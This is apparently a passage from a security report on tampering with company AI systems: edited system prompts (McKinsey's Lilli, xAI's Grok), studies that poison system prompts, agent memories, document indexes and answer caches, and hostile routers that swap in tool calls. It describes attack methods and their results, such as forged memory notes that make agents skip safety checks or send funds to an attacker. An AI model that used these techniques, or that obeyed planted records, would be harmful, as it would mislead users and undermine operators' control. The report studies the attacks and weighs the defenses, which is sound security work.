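Suppose the firm's gateway runs open-source software and is reachable from the internet so that staff can use the assistant at home. The firm updates it once a month. We can use the 2026 timings to roughly compare update schedules if we assume that a poisoned release stays available for two and a half hours, that attackers start exploiting a new flaw 36 hours after it becomes public, that the fix is out by then, and that updates happen at random times.

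| Update schedule | Chance of installing one poisoned release | Chance of still having the flaw when attacks begin |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version, once a month | 0.3% | 95% |
| Newest version, every day | 10% | 0% |
| Every day, skipping anything under three days old | 0% | 100% |
| Every day, skipping anything under three days old except security fixes | 0% | 0% |

The monthly chance of installing the poisoned release is 2.5 hours out of 720, and the daily chance is 2.5 out of 24. The 95% is the share of a 30-day month left after the 36 hours. The last row holds only if the update tool recognizes which releases are security fixes and attackers don't manage to pass off a poisoned release as one. PyPI recommends this kind of waiting period together with scanning for known flaws, and says that Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, exempt security fixes from the wait by default.

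The firm's monthly schedule protects it fairly well against poisoned packages but poorly against new flaws. The schedule would be much less dangerous if the gateway were reachable only from the firm's own network, because an attacker would have to get into that network before using a flaw.

None of these schedules affects the gateway password that the former contractor still knows. LiteLLM's leaked master key was public for about four and a half months before an attacker used it, so the lack of misuse so far is only weak evidence that the firm's password is safe.

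## Tampering with shared system prompts and settings

An intruder who reaches the invented firm's prompt store can change the assistant for all 40,000 users by editing one record, because every request includes the system prompt. If the application reads the record for each request, the edit takes effect with each user's next message, even in existing conversations. Some applications keep a copy in memory to save time, in which case the edit takes effect only when the copy expires or the program restarts.

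As with Bedrock's managed prompts, these changes don't need a software release. Companies want this so that staff who notice a bad answer can correct the wording in minutes. InfoQ's *The Platform Engineering Playbook for Production LLMs* argues for a shared platform with a common, versioned prompt registry. Version records make an edit easier to trace and undo, but a common registry also lets one edit reach several products.

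### The flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched its internal assistant, Lilli, in 2023 for chat, document analysis and search over the firm's research. On February 28, 2026, the start-up CodeWall had an AI agent attack Lilli without a login. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the attempt cost $20 in model usage.

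The agent began with Lilli's public technical documentation, which listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts requests from other programs. Of these, 22 did not require a login, and one of the 22 saved users' searches to the database. Its programmers had protected the values that users typed, but the code copied the names of the data fields straight into the database command, so anyone who chose those names could add to the command. This is a form of SQL injection. Error messages repeated the names back, and over fifteen attempts the agent learned enough from them to make the database return live records. Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

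CodeWall says the data within reach included 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the document index, as well as 95 configurations across 12 types of model, covering system prompts, safety rules and model settings. It says the system prompts were stored in the same database, and that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" with a single command. According to CodeWall, the possible results include subtly wrong financial models, and answers containing confidential details that staff might paste into documents for clients.

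CodeWall does not claim to have changed a prompt. It says it only confirmed each flaw and documented the evidence. It emailed McKinsey on March 1, and the next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on March 9. Two days later, McKinsey said in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that it had fixed the problem within hours, and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party accessed client data or confidential client information.

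### How much of the Lilli account holds up

The public evidence is stronger for the flaw than for what an attacker could have done with it.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could exploit a flaw in Lilli's backend | CodeWall's account; McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability without describing it |
| The agent read live records | CodeWall's account, without published output |
| The flaw also allowed changes to the database | CodeWall's account, without a published test |
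| Editing a prompt would have changed Lilli's answers for staff | Inference from where the prompts were stored; CodeWall reports no such edit |

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the attack technically plausible but objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between data it could have reached, data it read and data it took. CodeWall published no screenshots or test commands, and its large totals could be row counts rather than records it retrieved. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the 728,000 files on CodeWall's list were stored separately and "never at risk", so the agent may have seen only their names.

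CodeWall also has a commercial interest, since its post ends by inviting companies to try its testing service. Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee. However, he told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to correct gross errors, though that doesn't mean it endorsed every number.

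CodeWall's count of 95 covers several kinds of configuration, although an outside security director in The Stack's article speaks of "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall doesn't say how many of the 95 were prompts or how many Lilli was using.

McKinsey's statement covers client data but not prompts, so it doesn't rule out that someone edited a prompt before February. CodeWall says a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", which Kiledjian considers too absolute. A database that records every change would show the edit, and CodeWall doesn't explain how it could have known which records McKinsey kept.

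Despite these doubts, the case is good evidence that an ordinary bug can reach an AI system's instructions. *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, by D'Angelo, co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, argues that only the blast radius was specific to AI. According to CodeWall, staff sent Lilli more than 500,000 prompts a month. If every request had loaded the same edited prompt, a change left in place for a week would have reached about 117,000 requests. The true figure would probably be lower, since the 95 configurations suggest that different tasks used different prompts.

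### The edit that changed Grok

In May 2025, a prompt edit made inside Elon Musk's company xAI affected the public through Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, attributes this to an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

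xAI did not name the person responsible. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the company said that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, and it promised new checks on employees. It had already had a similar problem in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that discussed misinformation spread by Musk and Donald Trump. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that an xAI co-founder blamed that episode on an employee's unapproved edit.

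If xAI's account is right, one person with write access changed what a widely used chatbot told the public, without changing the model. An outsider with the same access could have made the same edit, though the case doesn't show how hard that access would be to get. It does show that a review process is weak protection if the people subject to it can bypass it, since an intruder using a stolen employee account may be able to bypass it too.

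xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders check them only if the published copy matches the one in use. In July 2025 the company blamed a particular line in the system prompt for a run of antisemitic posts. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line was missing from the published history, and that xAI was updating its public copy by hand.

### Tests of poisoned prompts

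Researchers have also poisoned system prompts to test how far models follow them. In 2025 one team tried several poisoning strategies on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a large and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were rating the emotion in a sentence, spotting spam, finding vulnerabilities in code, answering logic questions and comparing decimal numbers. The team graded each combination as highly, partly or not effective.

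- **Plain false instructions** were highly effective on every model and task. When the system prompt declared that the code was free of vulnerabilities, for example, models missed ones they had found before. The team's explanation is that such instructions are clear, easy to follow and break no rule that the model would enforce.
- **Misleading worked examples** affected fewer requests, because the user's question had to resemble the examples. They worked best on comparing decimals. They also had more effect when the application sent earlier turns of the conversation along with the new question, so that past mistakes reinforced the pattern.
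- **Faulty reasoning steps** worked well on models that answer directly, less well on large reasoning models and poorly on the small one. Large reasoning models sometimes noticed that the steps were inconsistent and hesitated. In the decimal task the examples reached correct answers by a bad method, so someone skimming the prompt might have seen nothing wrong.

None of these strategies used a jailbreak, meaning a trick to get around a model's safety training.

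Edits like these would affect anyone who asked a relevant question, and somebody would probably notice. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) tested whether a system prompt could make a model wrong about one chosen question while it answered everything else as usual. Their program started with a readable prompt, had an LLM rewrite it repeatedly, and then made small changes to single words, keeping those that moved the model toward both goals. The program used 10 paraphrases of the target question and 20 ordinary questions, and Pham and Le then tested the final prompt on 100 new paraphrases and 1,000 new ordinary questions.

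On GPT-4o-mini, the score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell from 99 to 52 out of 100 on the target questions. On ordinary questions it was 71, compared with 68 for a hand-written prompt. Each target cost about $2. The test on commercial models covered only ten target questions per model. GPT-3.5 and some of the small open models also got noticeably worse at ordinary questions, so the effect was less selective on those models.

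Automated checks, including one that used GPT-5 as a judge, flagged fewer than 7% of the poisoned prompts. By comparison, GPT-5 caught about 81% of the prompts from an older method that produces gibberish. Pham and Le did not test whether human readers would notice the poisoned prompts. In their scenario, a user downloads a bad prompt from a public marketplace, but an intruder who broke into a prompt store could install the same text without persuading anyone to download it.

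### What limits the attacker

A model may refuse to follow harmful system instructions. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used system-level instructions to direct five models to give false health advice, then asked each model ten health questions twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave disinformation all 20 times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20.

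Some later results are better. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted completely, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable. But that test used messages typed by users, so it doesn't show how the same models would respond to a request in the system prompt. In another study of medical advice, summarized in Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*, even flagship models were highly susceptible to injected instructions.

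These tests used obvious falsehoods, which a model can recognize more easily than a false supplier address. Someone who changes settings instead, by switching the firm's assistant to a weaker model or removing a folder from its searches, gives the model no instruction to refuse. D'Angelo notes that companies may keep routing rules and retrieval settings in the same editable database as prompts.

Later messages can override a poisoned prompt, but often only in part. In the 2025 poisoning tests, asking the model to think step by step did not help. In the decimal task, only a user message that spelled out the correct procedure in detail prevented the error, and users who know the procedure that well rarely need to ask. Model developers are also working to make system prompts harder to override. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset meant to train leading models to follow the system message when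 a user's message conflicts with it. Such training should make a system prompt altered by an intruder just as hard for users to override.

Attackers who edit a system prompt also risk being noticed, because the side effects can be hard to predict. After another directive in July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the directive following a public outcry. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". An attacker who can't test an edit privately may learn about its side effects at the same time as the victims.

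Suppose one in every 1,000 affected users at the invented firm reports a strange answer. About 10,000 people use the assistant each day, so an edit that visibly changes every answer would bring about ten reports on the first day. An edit that matters only when someone emails Harlow Supplies might affect 20 people a day, so the first report would take about 50 days on average. The firm might learn of the problem sooner if Dana Reyes at Harlow asks why nobody has written.

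## Tampering with memory, document stores and answer caches

Unlike an edit to the system prompt, a forged memory or document reaches users only when the application chooses it over genuine records for one of their requests. The intruder therefore has to guess what the victims will ask, but the forgery is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in any other conversation.

### How a record gets into the prompt

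Most memory stores and document indexes rank records by meaning. When the application saves a record, a small *embedding model* turns its text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user sends a request, the same model turns it into a vector. The software calculates the *cosine similarity* between the request and each record, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The records with the highest scores, usually the top three to ten, go into the prompt.

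Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If every vector has length 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position. Suppose the request to email Harlow Supplies has the vector (0.80, 0.60) and the genuine record of Dana Reyes's address has (0.96, 0.28). The score is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.94. The last column gives the same four records' scores against a question about the user's holidays, which has the vector (0, 1).

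| Record | Vector | Score for the Harlow request | Score for the holiday question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged address for Harlow | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Dana Reyes's genuine address | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| User likes short emails | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| User is on leave in August | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If the application retrieves the top two records, the Harlow request returns both addresses and the holiday question returns neither. If it retrieves the top three, the forged address also enters the holiday conversation, where it probably has no effect. In a store with thousands of records, a better match would usually rank third instead.

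Some memory records enter every prompt without having to match the request. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in MemoryOS, a memory system for agents that includes all of the most recent exchanges in every prompt until newer ones replace them. MemoryOS sorts older exchanges into topics and, for each request, retrieves the best-matching topics and the best-matching exchanges within them. A forged entry among the recent exchanges would affect every request for a short time, while one among the older exchanges would affect only related requests but could last much longer.

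### Forged notes about finished work

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who can write to an agent's memory store but can't change the model or the system prompt, or watch the agent work. The attack, FARMA, adds entries that look like the agent's own notes and falsely record that it has already completed a safety check. If the agent reuses its notes to save time, it skips the check.

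The attacker writes three of these notes, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The extra notes make it more likely that a forgery reaches the prompt. They also defeat filters that discard whatever disagrees with the majority, because most of the notes are now forged. Every forged note is labeled as verified and lists the agent as its source.

The team ran 50 trials on each of three simulated agents. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully with an empty memory and then took the attacker's chosen action after the poisoning. An agent that imports patient records skipped its checks in all 50 trials, whether it ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 52% of the time against a question-answering agent and 48% against a shopping agent. According to the team, the medical agent was more vulnerable because it made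 a yes-or-no choice with no other evidence in its prompt, while the other two agents' prompts included search results or product listings that competed with the forged notes.

Write access is a realistic assumption for a backend breach, but other parts of the test favor the attacker. The comparison runs started from an empty store, so the forged notes may have had few real entries to outrank. The models also date from 2024. The 100% figure shows what can happen when most of the notes an agent retrieves are forged, which is less likely in a store with years of real entries.

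The team also built a filter called SENTINEL, which scores new entries for signs of forgery, such as claiming more past runs than the store contains. It cut the success rate to 0% on the medical and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 genuine notes. But some of the signs came from FARMA's own templates, and in a preliminary test the filter gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the notes. An intruder who can write directly to the database may also bypass a filter that sits in front of it.

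### Planting records without access to the store

In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), an attacker poisons an agent's memory by giving it a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, runs the code in the file, which builds a memory store with 100 ordinary records of past tasks and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The agent searched once by meaning and once by shared words and kept the top three results of each search, so a poisoned record needed to rank in the top three of only one.

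Srivastava and He counted retrieved records, not unsafe actions, so the 48% is not an attack success rate. The attack also requires an agent that runs code from an outsider's document, which already gives the outsider much of what a backend breach would. The experiment is better evidence of how well a carefully worded record competes for retrieval in a small store than of how easily an outsider can insert one.

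Many memory systems save facts that a model has extracted and rewritten, not the conversation itself, which weakens many older attacks. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two of these attacks on three such systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0). AgentPoison succeeded 0–31% of the time and MINJA 1–26%. Against a plain document index, which stores text unchanged, AgentPoison succeeded 43–72% of the time. Rewriting is therefore a partial defense that document stores usually lack.

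Wang and colleagues' own attack succeeded 77–95% of the time on the three rewriting systems, in tests where each store held 2,000 genuine memories and one planted one. The attacker sends one chat message that ties a false statement to an invented name. The extracting model tends to copy names exactly and keep linked facts together, so the name and the statement both survive the rewriting. The attacker uses a public embedding model to choose a name that makes any request containing it score high against the planted record, while ordinary requests don't.

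These success rates cover only requests that contain the invented name. Few victims would type it unprompted, so the attacker has to hide the name in a document or message that the victim's assistant reads, or guess the victim's habits. A planted record has no effect unless it matches someone's request. When Wang and colleagues planted the false statement without the name as a control, the memory systems saved it in at least 87% of attempts, but it never came first in the results for any test question.

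InjecMEM also uses one message and no access to the store. Part of the message is a long passage full of words about the target topic, which makes the memory system file it under that topic. The rest is a short string, optimized to make the model produce a fixed output wherever the string lands in the prompt. On MemoryOS with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, the system retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of related questions. When it did, the model gave the attacker's output 76.6% of the time, so the attack worked on 35.6% of related questions overall. On MemGPT, another memory system, the attack worked on 18.1%. The retrieval rate also fell, from 61% for the first related question to 35% over the first fifty.

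The attacker needs the model's weights to optimize the string. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter model failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Tuning on two models of the family, however, raised success on the 14-billion version to 64% when that version retrieved the record. The attack is therefore a realistic threat to companies that run a well-known open-weight model, but much less of a threat to the invented firm, which rents its model.

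| Study | What the attacker can do | What the study measures | Result | Assumption that helps the attacker most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARMA | Write to the store | Agent skips a safety check or comparison | 48–100% | Little genuine history to compete with |
| MemoryGraft | Give the agent a document | Poisoned share of retrieved records | 48% | Agent runs code from documents |
| MemPoison | Chat with the agent, or plant content it reads | Answers that follow the false record | 77–95% on three memory systems | The victim's request contains an invented name |
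| InjecMEM | Send one message | Answers that match a fixed output | 18–36% | Attacker has the model's weights |

Readers can't use the results column to rank the attacks, because each study measures something different. Karamchandani and colleagues decline to compare their rates with those of older attacks for the same reason.

### What write access adds

The best evidence on this comes from two tests in MemPoison that used the same model in different roles. In the first, separate memory software decided what to save and Claude Opus 4.6 only wrote the answers; the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In the second, the attacker chatted with Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant whose model also decides what to remember. Opus 4.6 saved the attacker's false medical advice in 20% of attempts, and the whole attack worked in 12%. GPT-5.4 was less resistant, at 71%, and three other models failed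 every time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training helps more when a model decides what to store than when it reads what is already stored. The two tests used different software and different false statements, which may explain part of the gap between 88% and 12%. The gap is still a good reason to expect write access to matter most for operators with strong models, because an intruder who has it skips the step where those models were most likely to refuse.

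An intruder with write access can also do several things that a message sender can't:

- **Replace the genuine record.** All four studies add records and leave the real ones in place. Someone who overwrites Dana Reyes's address has no competing record to outrank.
- **Read the store first**, if the access allows it, and copy the wording of the records that people use most.
- **Forge the labels**, as FARMA does, so that software which trusts entries by their stated source accepts them.
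- **Choose the victims**, instead of reaching only the people who share a memory with the attacker.

Tampering with a record does not force the model to act on it. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks, with the same malicious instructions placed either in a tool's results or in the agent's retrieved memory. The strongest model almost never obeyed instructions in tool results, but it obeyed 55.1% of those in memory. Warnings in the system prompt helped a great deal against instructions in tool results but much less against those in memory, which the models seemed to treat as their own history.

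Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of corrupted memory helped more, reducing the attack success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test used only 31 single-step tasks, and the training examples resembled the attacks, so the result may not carry over to longer tasks or new kinds of forgery. A firm that rents its model may not be able to train it this way.

### When one person's record reaches another

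How far a planted memory spreads depends mainly on whether users share a store. ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. It kept the history of all users, sessions and apps in one database and fed it back to the agent. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues sent an ElizaOS agent a Discord message that contained an invented history, formatted like the agent's own records, and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question, and ElizaOS saved the entire message. When a different user later asked the agent on X to send cryptocurrency, the agent sent it to the attacker's address.

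That transfer used test currency, but the agent went through all the steps of a real payment. In an earlier test, the team had marked outside content as untrusted, which stopped a simpler attack in which a reply on X asked the agent for money. The marking did not stop the false history, because the agent retrieved it as memory. The team also inserted an instruction directly into another agent's database, which also redirected a later transfer. Because all users shared one store, a Discord account was about as useful to the attacker as direct access to the database.

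If each user has a separate memory, a chat message can poison only the sender's own. To reach other users, an attacker without backend access has to get each victim's assistant to read a malicious document or email. But Wang and colleagues point out that shared assistants are becoming more common in workplaces. Their examples include Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that serves a whole Slack channel and builds up context from all its members.

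This kind of separation gives little protection against an intruder who has broken into the memory service itself. AgentCore's default role, for example, let one agent write to another's memory. At the invented firm, an intruder who wanted to change Harlow's address for everyone could add 40,000 forged memories through the assistant's service account. Adding one forged page to the document index through the indexing program would be less work and leave fewer traces. The page would reach the 20 or so people who email Harlow each day, as long as it ranked high enough for their requests.

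Agents that keep no history between sessions are still vulnerable during a session. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested two web-browsing agents running mainly on GPT-4o. One, Agent-E, starts each session afresh, so the team altered its stored plan for the current task. The attacker's goal was to make the agent send the user's personal details to an outside website. Even with defenses in the system prompt, the most carefully written changes succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on the other agent, Browser-use. Changes unrelated to the user's task worked only 19% of the time on Browser-use.

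In a separate test on Agent-E, altered plans that fitted the user's task changed 94.7% of the agent's answers to opinion questions but only 18.7% of its answers to factual questions. The model could check a country's population against what it already knew or found on the web, but it can't check a supplier's email address this way, which makes private business facts a good target for forgery.

### Answer caches

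An answer cache also relies on similarity, returning a stored answer when the stored question scores above a threshold set by the operator. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, consider poisoning a cache more serious than poisoning a document store because a cached answer goes to the user without a model reading it first, whereas a model that reads a forged document can still discount it or weigh it against other records.

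*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary user can poison a shared cache. The attacker asks a question that contains a malicious instruction and a string of characters chosen to give the question nearly the same vector as a harmless one. The cache stores the model's answer. When someone else asks the harmless question, they get the stored answer to the attacker's question. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the cache uses, since a string tuned on a public model often works on others. The attacker can tell from response times whether a question has hit the cache.

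The team tested 50 everyday questions. The planted entry came back for 83–87% of them on GPTCache, an open-source cache, 78–81% on Amazon's service and 87–88% on Microsoft's. The lower figure in each range is for a version of the attack that is harder to detect because it does most of its testing on a local copy. When the cache served an agent, the attack could also trigger harmful actions. In one simulation, a user asked a trading agent about market news, and the agent placed the attacker's planted order to sell 5,000 shares.

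The weakness arises because a cache saves money by treating similar questions as the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how accurate this can be. If *h* is the share of all questions that match a particular entry, and *c* is the share that its answer fits, then at least 1 − *c*/*h* of the matches are wrong, because the correct matches can't outnumber the questions that the answer fits. For example, if an entry matches 1% of all questions but its answer fits only 0.8%, at least 20% of its matches are wrong.

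Caches can return wrong answers without any attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed 63,796 real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. In 84% of the matches, the two prompts needed different answers according to the benchmark's labels. A few wrong answers are therefore weak evidence of tampering.

#### Defenses for caches

The most reliable defense against other users is to give each user a separate cache, but then users can't benefit from one another's questions, which is most of the saving. Four cheaper ideas keep the shared cache:

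- A *perplexity filter* rejects questions whose text looks unnatural to a language model, as optimized strings often do.
- *Key salting* mixes a secret string into every question before calculating its vector, so that outsiders can't reproduce the vectors.
- LaCache, which Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, propose, has a small model write the first 20 or so tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the start of the stored one.
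- *Deletion Gain*, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, removes parts of the stored question. If the shortened question matches the new one better than the full question did, the removed part was probably the attacker's addition. A second check looks for signs that the removed part influenced the stored answer.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared these with an LLM that judges each match. They tested the defenses on three kinds of poisoned entries, about 800 of each, and set every defense to reject about 5% of legitimate matches. The table shows the share of poisoned entries that each defense blocked.

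| Defense | Key collision | False answer added by template | False answer in fluent wording | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 43% | 2% | 5% | 79 ms |
| Key salting | 100% | 61% | 38% | None |
| LaCache | 100% | 37% | 39% | 109 ms |
| LLM judge | 100% | 70% | 72% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain | 98% | 96% | 82% | 0.02 ms |

Key salting looks better here than in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' own test, where it cut the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. The main reason is probably that the 5% setting allows a higher similarity threshold. Raising the threshold blocked 96% of key collisions without salt.

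LaCache's weak results on the other two attacks also need explaining, because Liang and colleagues report that it cut attacks to almost zero while keeping over 90% of legitimate cache use. Their proof that it works assumes that a malicious answer differs substantially in meaning from the right one and that the difference shows in the opening words. A wrong answer in nearly the same words as the right one, such as "Send it to" followed by a false address, breaks that assumption.

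Deletion Gain cut the share of planted entries that delivered a false answer from 91.6% to 1.4% for key-collision attacks and from 30.0% to 0.6% for fluently worded ones. The share fell from 58.7% to 8.7% against an attacker who knew the victim's exact question and optimized against the defense. Deletion Gain's inventors also wrote the fluent attacks in the comparison, so other teams need to confirm its lead against them.

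All of this work assumes that the attacker can't edit the cache. An intruder who can edit it doesn't need a collision, because they can leave a genuine question in place and change its answer. Deletion Gain would then find no suspicious text in the question. LaCache stores its check value separately from the answer, so an intruder could change the ending of an answer, or all of it, and leave the old check value alone. The check would still pass unless the software recalculated the value from the stored answer. An expiry time on each entry limits how long an edit lasts, but the intruder can make it again.

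The invented firm has no answer cache. If it added one shared by all teams, and 2% of its 50,000 daily requests asked about the hotel allowance, an attacker who changed that one stored answer would mislead people 1,000 times a day.

### Why deleting the planted record may not be enough

Memory systems make new records out of old ones. MemoryOS saves each question with the assistant's answer, so an answer shaped by a forged record becomes a new entry. The agent in MemoryGraft records each task that it judges successful. If it follows a forged shortcut and finishes the task, it saves the shortcut as its own experience. Other systems regularly merge related memories into summaries, which can carry a false statement into text that an intruder never touched.

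Wang and colleagues tested whether their planted memory would survive up to 40 rounds of ordinary conversation while the system merged, updated or forgot memories. The attack still worked 92% of the time with merging, 95% with updating and 90% with forgetting. Merging did more harm to the genuine memories, reducing the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 93% after 10 rounds to 81% after 40. The researchers did not measure what remained after deleting the planted memory, which would depend on how many copies the system had made by then.

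The copies are also hard to recognize. The assistant writes them at ordinary times, through its usual account, so their labels are accurate. Srivastava and He propose that agents sign the records of their own successful tasks and ignore anything unsigned. This would block a forged record that arrives from outside, but if a forgery ever influenced a task, the agent would sign the resulting record as genuine. (The section on containment returns to labels that record where a memory came from.)

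Suppose an intruder adds a forged page with a new address for Harlow to the firm's document index, and the firm finds and deletes it after five working days. If the assistant used the page for 20 requests a day, it used it 100 times. If it also saved the address to the user's memory in half of those conversations, each with a different user, 50 people's memories now contain the address. The assistant will keep using it for them after the page is gone. An administrator who searches for records written by the intruder's account would find the forged page but none of the 50 memories.

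## Tampering with gateways, routers and orchestrators

Every request and answer passes through the gateway, so an intruder there can choose which ones to change, whereas someone planting a forged memory has to guess what people will ask. An intruder in the orchestrator instead controls which agent or tool handles each step and what the user finally receives.

### Between two encrypted connections

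A gateway sits between two encrypted connections because it has to read the model's name to route each request and replace the application's key with the provider's. In a classic man-in-the-middle attack, an outsider has to break the encryption or forge a certificate to get between two parties. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls a gateway needs to do neither, because the customer chose to put it there.

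Customers agree to let the gateway read their traffic, which in practice also lets it rewrite that traffic. A model's response can contain text for a person to read and structured data for software to act on, such as a tool call. Luo and colleagues found that popular coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, act on the structured data without checking where it came from. If the gateway substitutes another tool call in the right format, the agent runs it as though the model had written it.

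Suppose the firm's model answers the Harlow request with a correct email to Dana Reyes, and someone using the contractor's old password changes the recipient at the gateway. The application sends the email to the new address. Better training or a stricter system prompt would not have helped, because the model made no mistake. The application's log also shows the new address, because the application never received the original. The application then reports the result to the model in its next request, which also passes through the gateway, so the intruder can change what the model is told about the email.

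Many applications let customers choose the gateway that carries their traffic. Luo and colleagues examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. Choosing a gateway made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those allowed it.

Requests may also pass through several gateways in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. That reseller buys from a larger reseller, which uses OpenRouter, which calls the company that runs the model. Each of the four can read and change everything that passes through it, but the developer's settings list only the first reseller.

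### Hostile routers on the open market

The best evidence that people exploit this position comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's tasks through it. They ran every tool call that came back on an isolated machine and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. They also let the routers see AWS login details and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and monitored whether either was used.

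| What happened | Paid routers (of 28) | Free routers (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Someone used the planted AWS login | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The count of nine injecting routers is probably too low. It includes only routers that turned a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. Two of the nine did so only under particular conditions, so a quick test would have missed them, and other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met. The tests would also have missed a router that copied credentials but never used them.

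The sample of paid routers is too small to tell whether paying for a router makes it safer. There was one case among the 28 paid routers (3.6%) and eight among the 400 free ones (2%), but the true share for paid routers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The researchers, whom Crosley quotes, say only that paid access "does not prove tool-call integrity".

The sample consisted of commodity routers, mostly from Chinese-language markets, and left out services for large companies. Some of the operators were probably hostile from the start, since offering cheap or free access is a good way to collect other people's credentials. Tampering with customers' tool calls is therefore probably much less common among established gateways than the 2% found in this sample.

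The study is still relevant to reputable gateways, because an intruder who takes one over can do everything that a hostile operator can. The malware in LiteLLM's March release, for example, ran inside the gateway program, although it stole credentials instead of changing answers. The victims of such a breach may be more exposed than the customers of a free router, because a company is more likely to send confidential work and powerful credentials through a gateway it trusts, and less likely to suspect that gateway when something goes wrong. However, an established operator has staff who can investigate and tell customers what happened.

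### Poorly secured routers

A router can also become dangerous without its operator intending any harm. Liu, Shou and colleagues ran two experiments on this.

In one test, the team deliberately leaked one of its own OpenAI keys. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that they posted it on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share access to models. Strangers used the key for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 and more than seven sessions with the coding agent Codex. The traffic in at least one session contained several credentials. Crosley notes that the team could not always tell whether router operators or unrelated people had reused the key.

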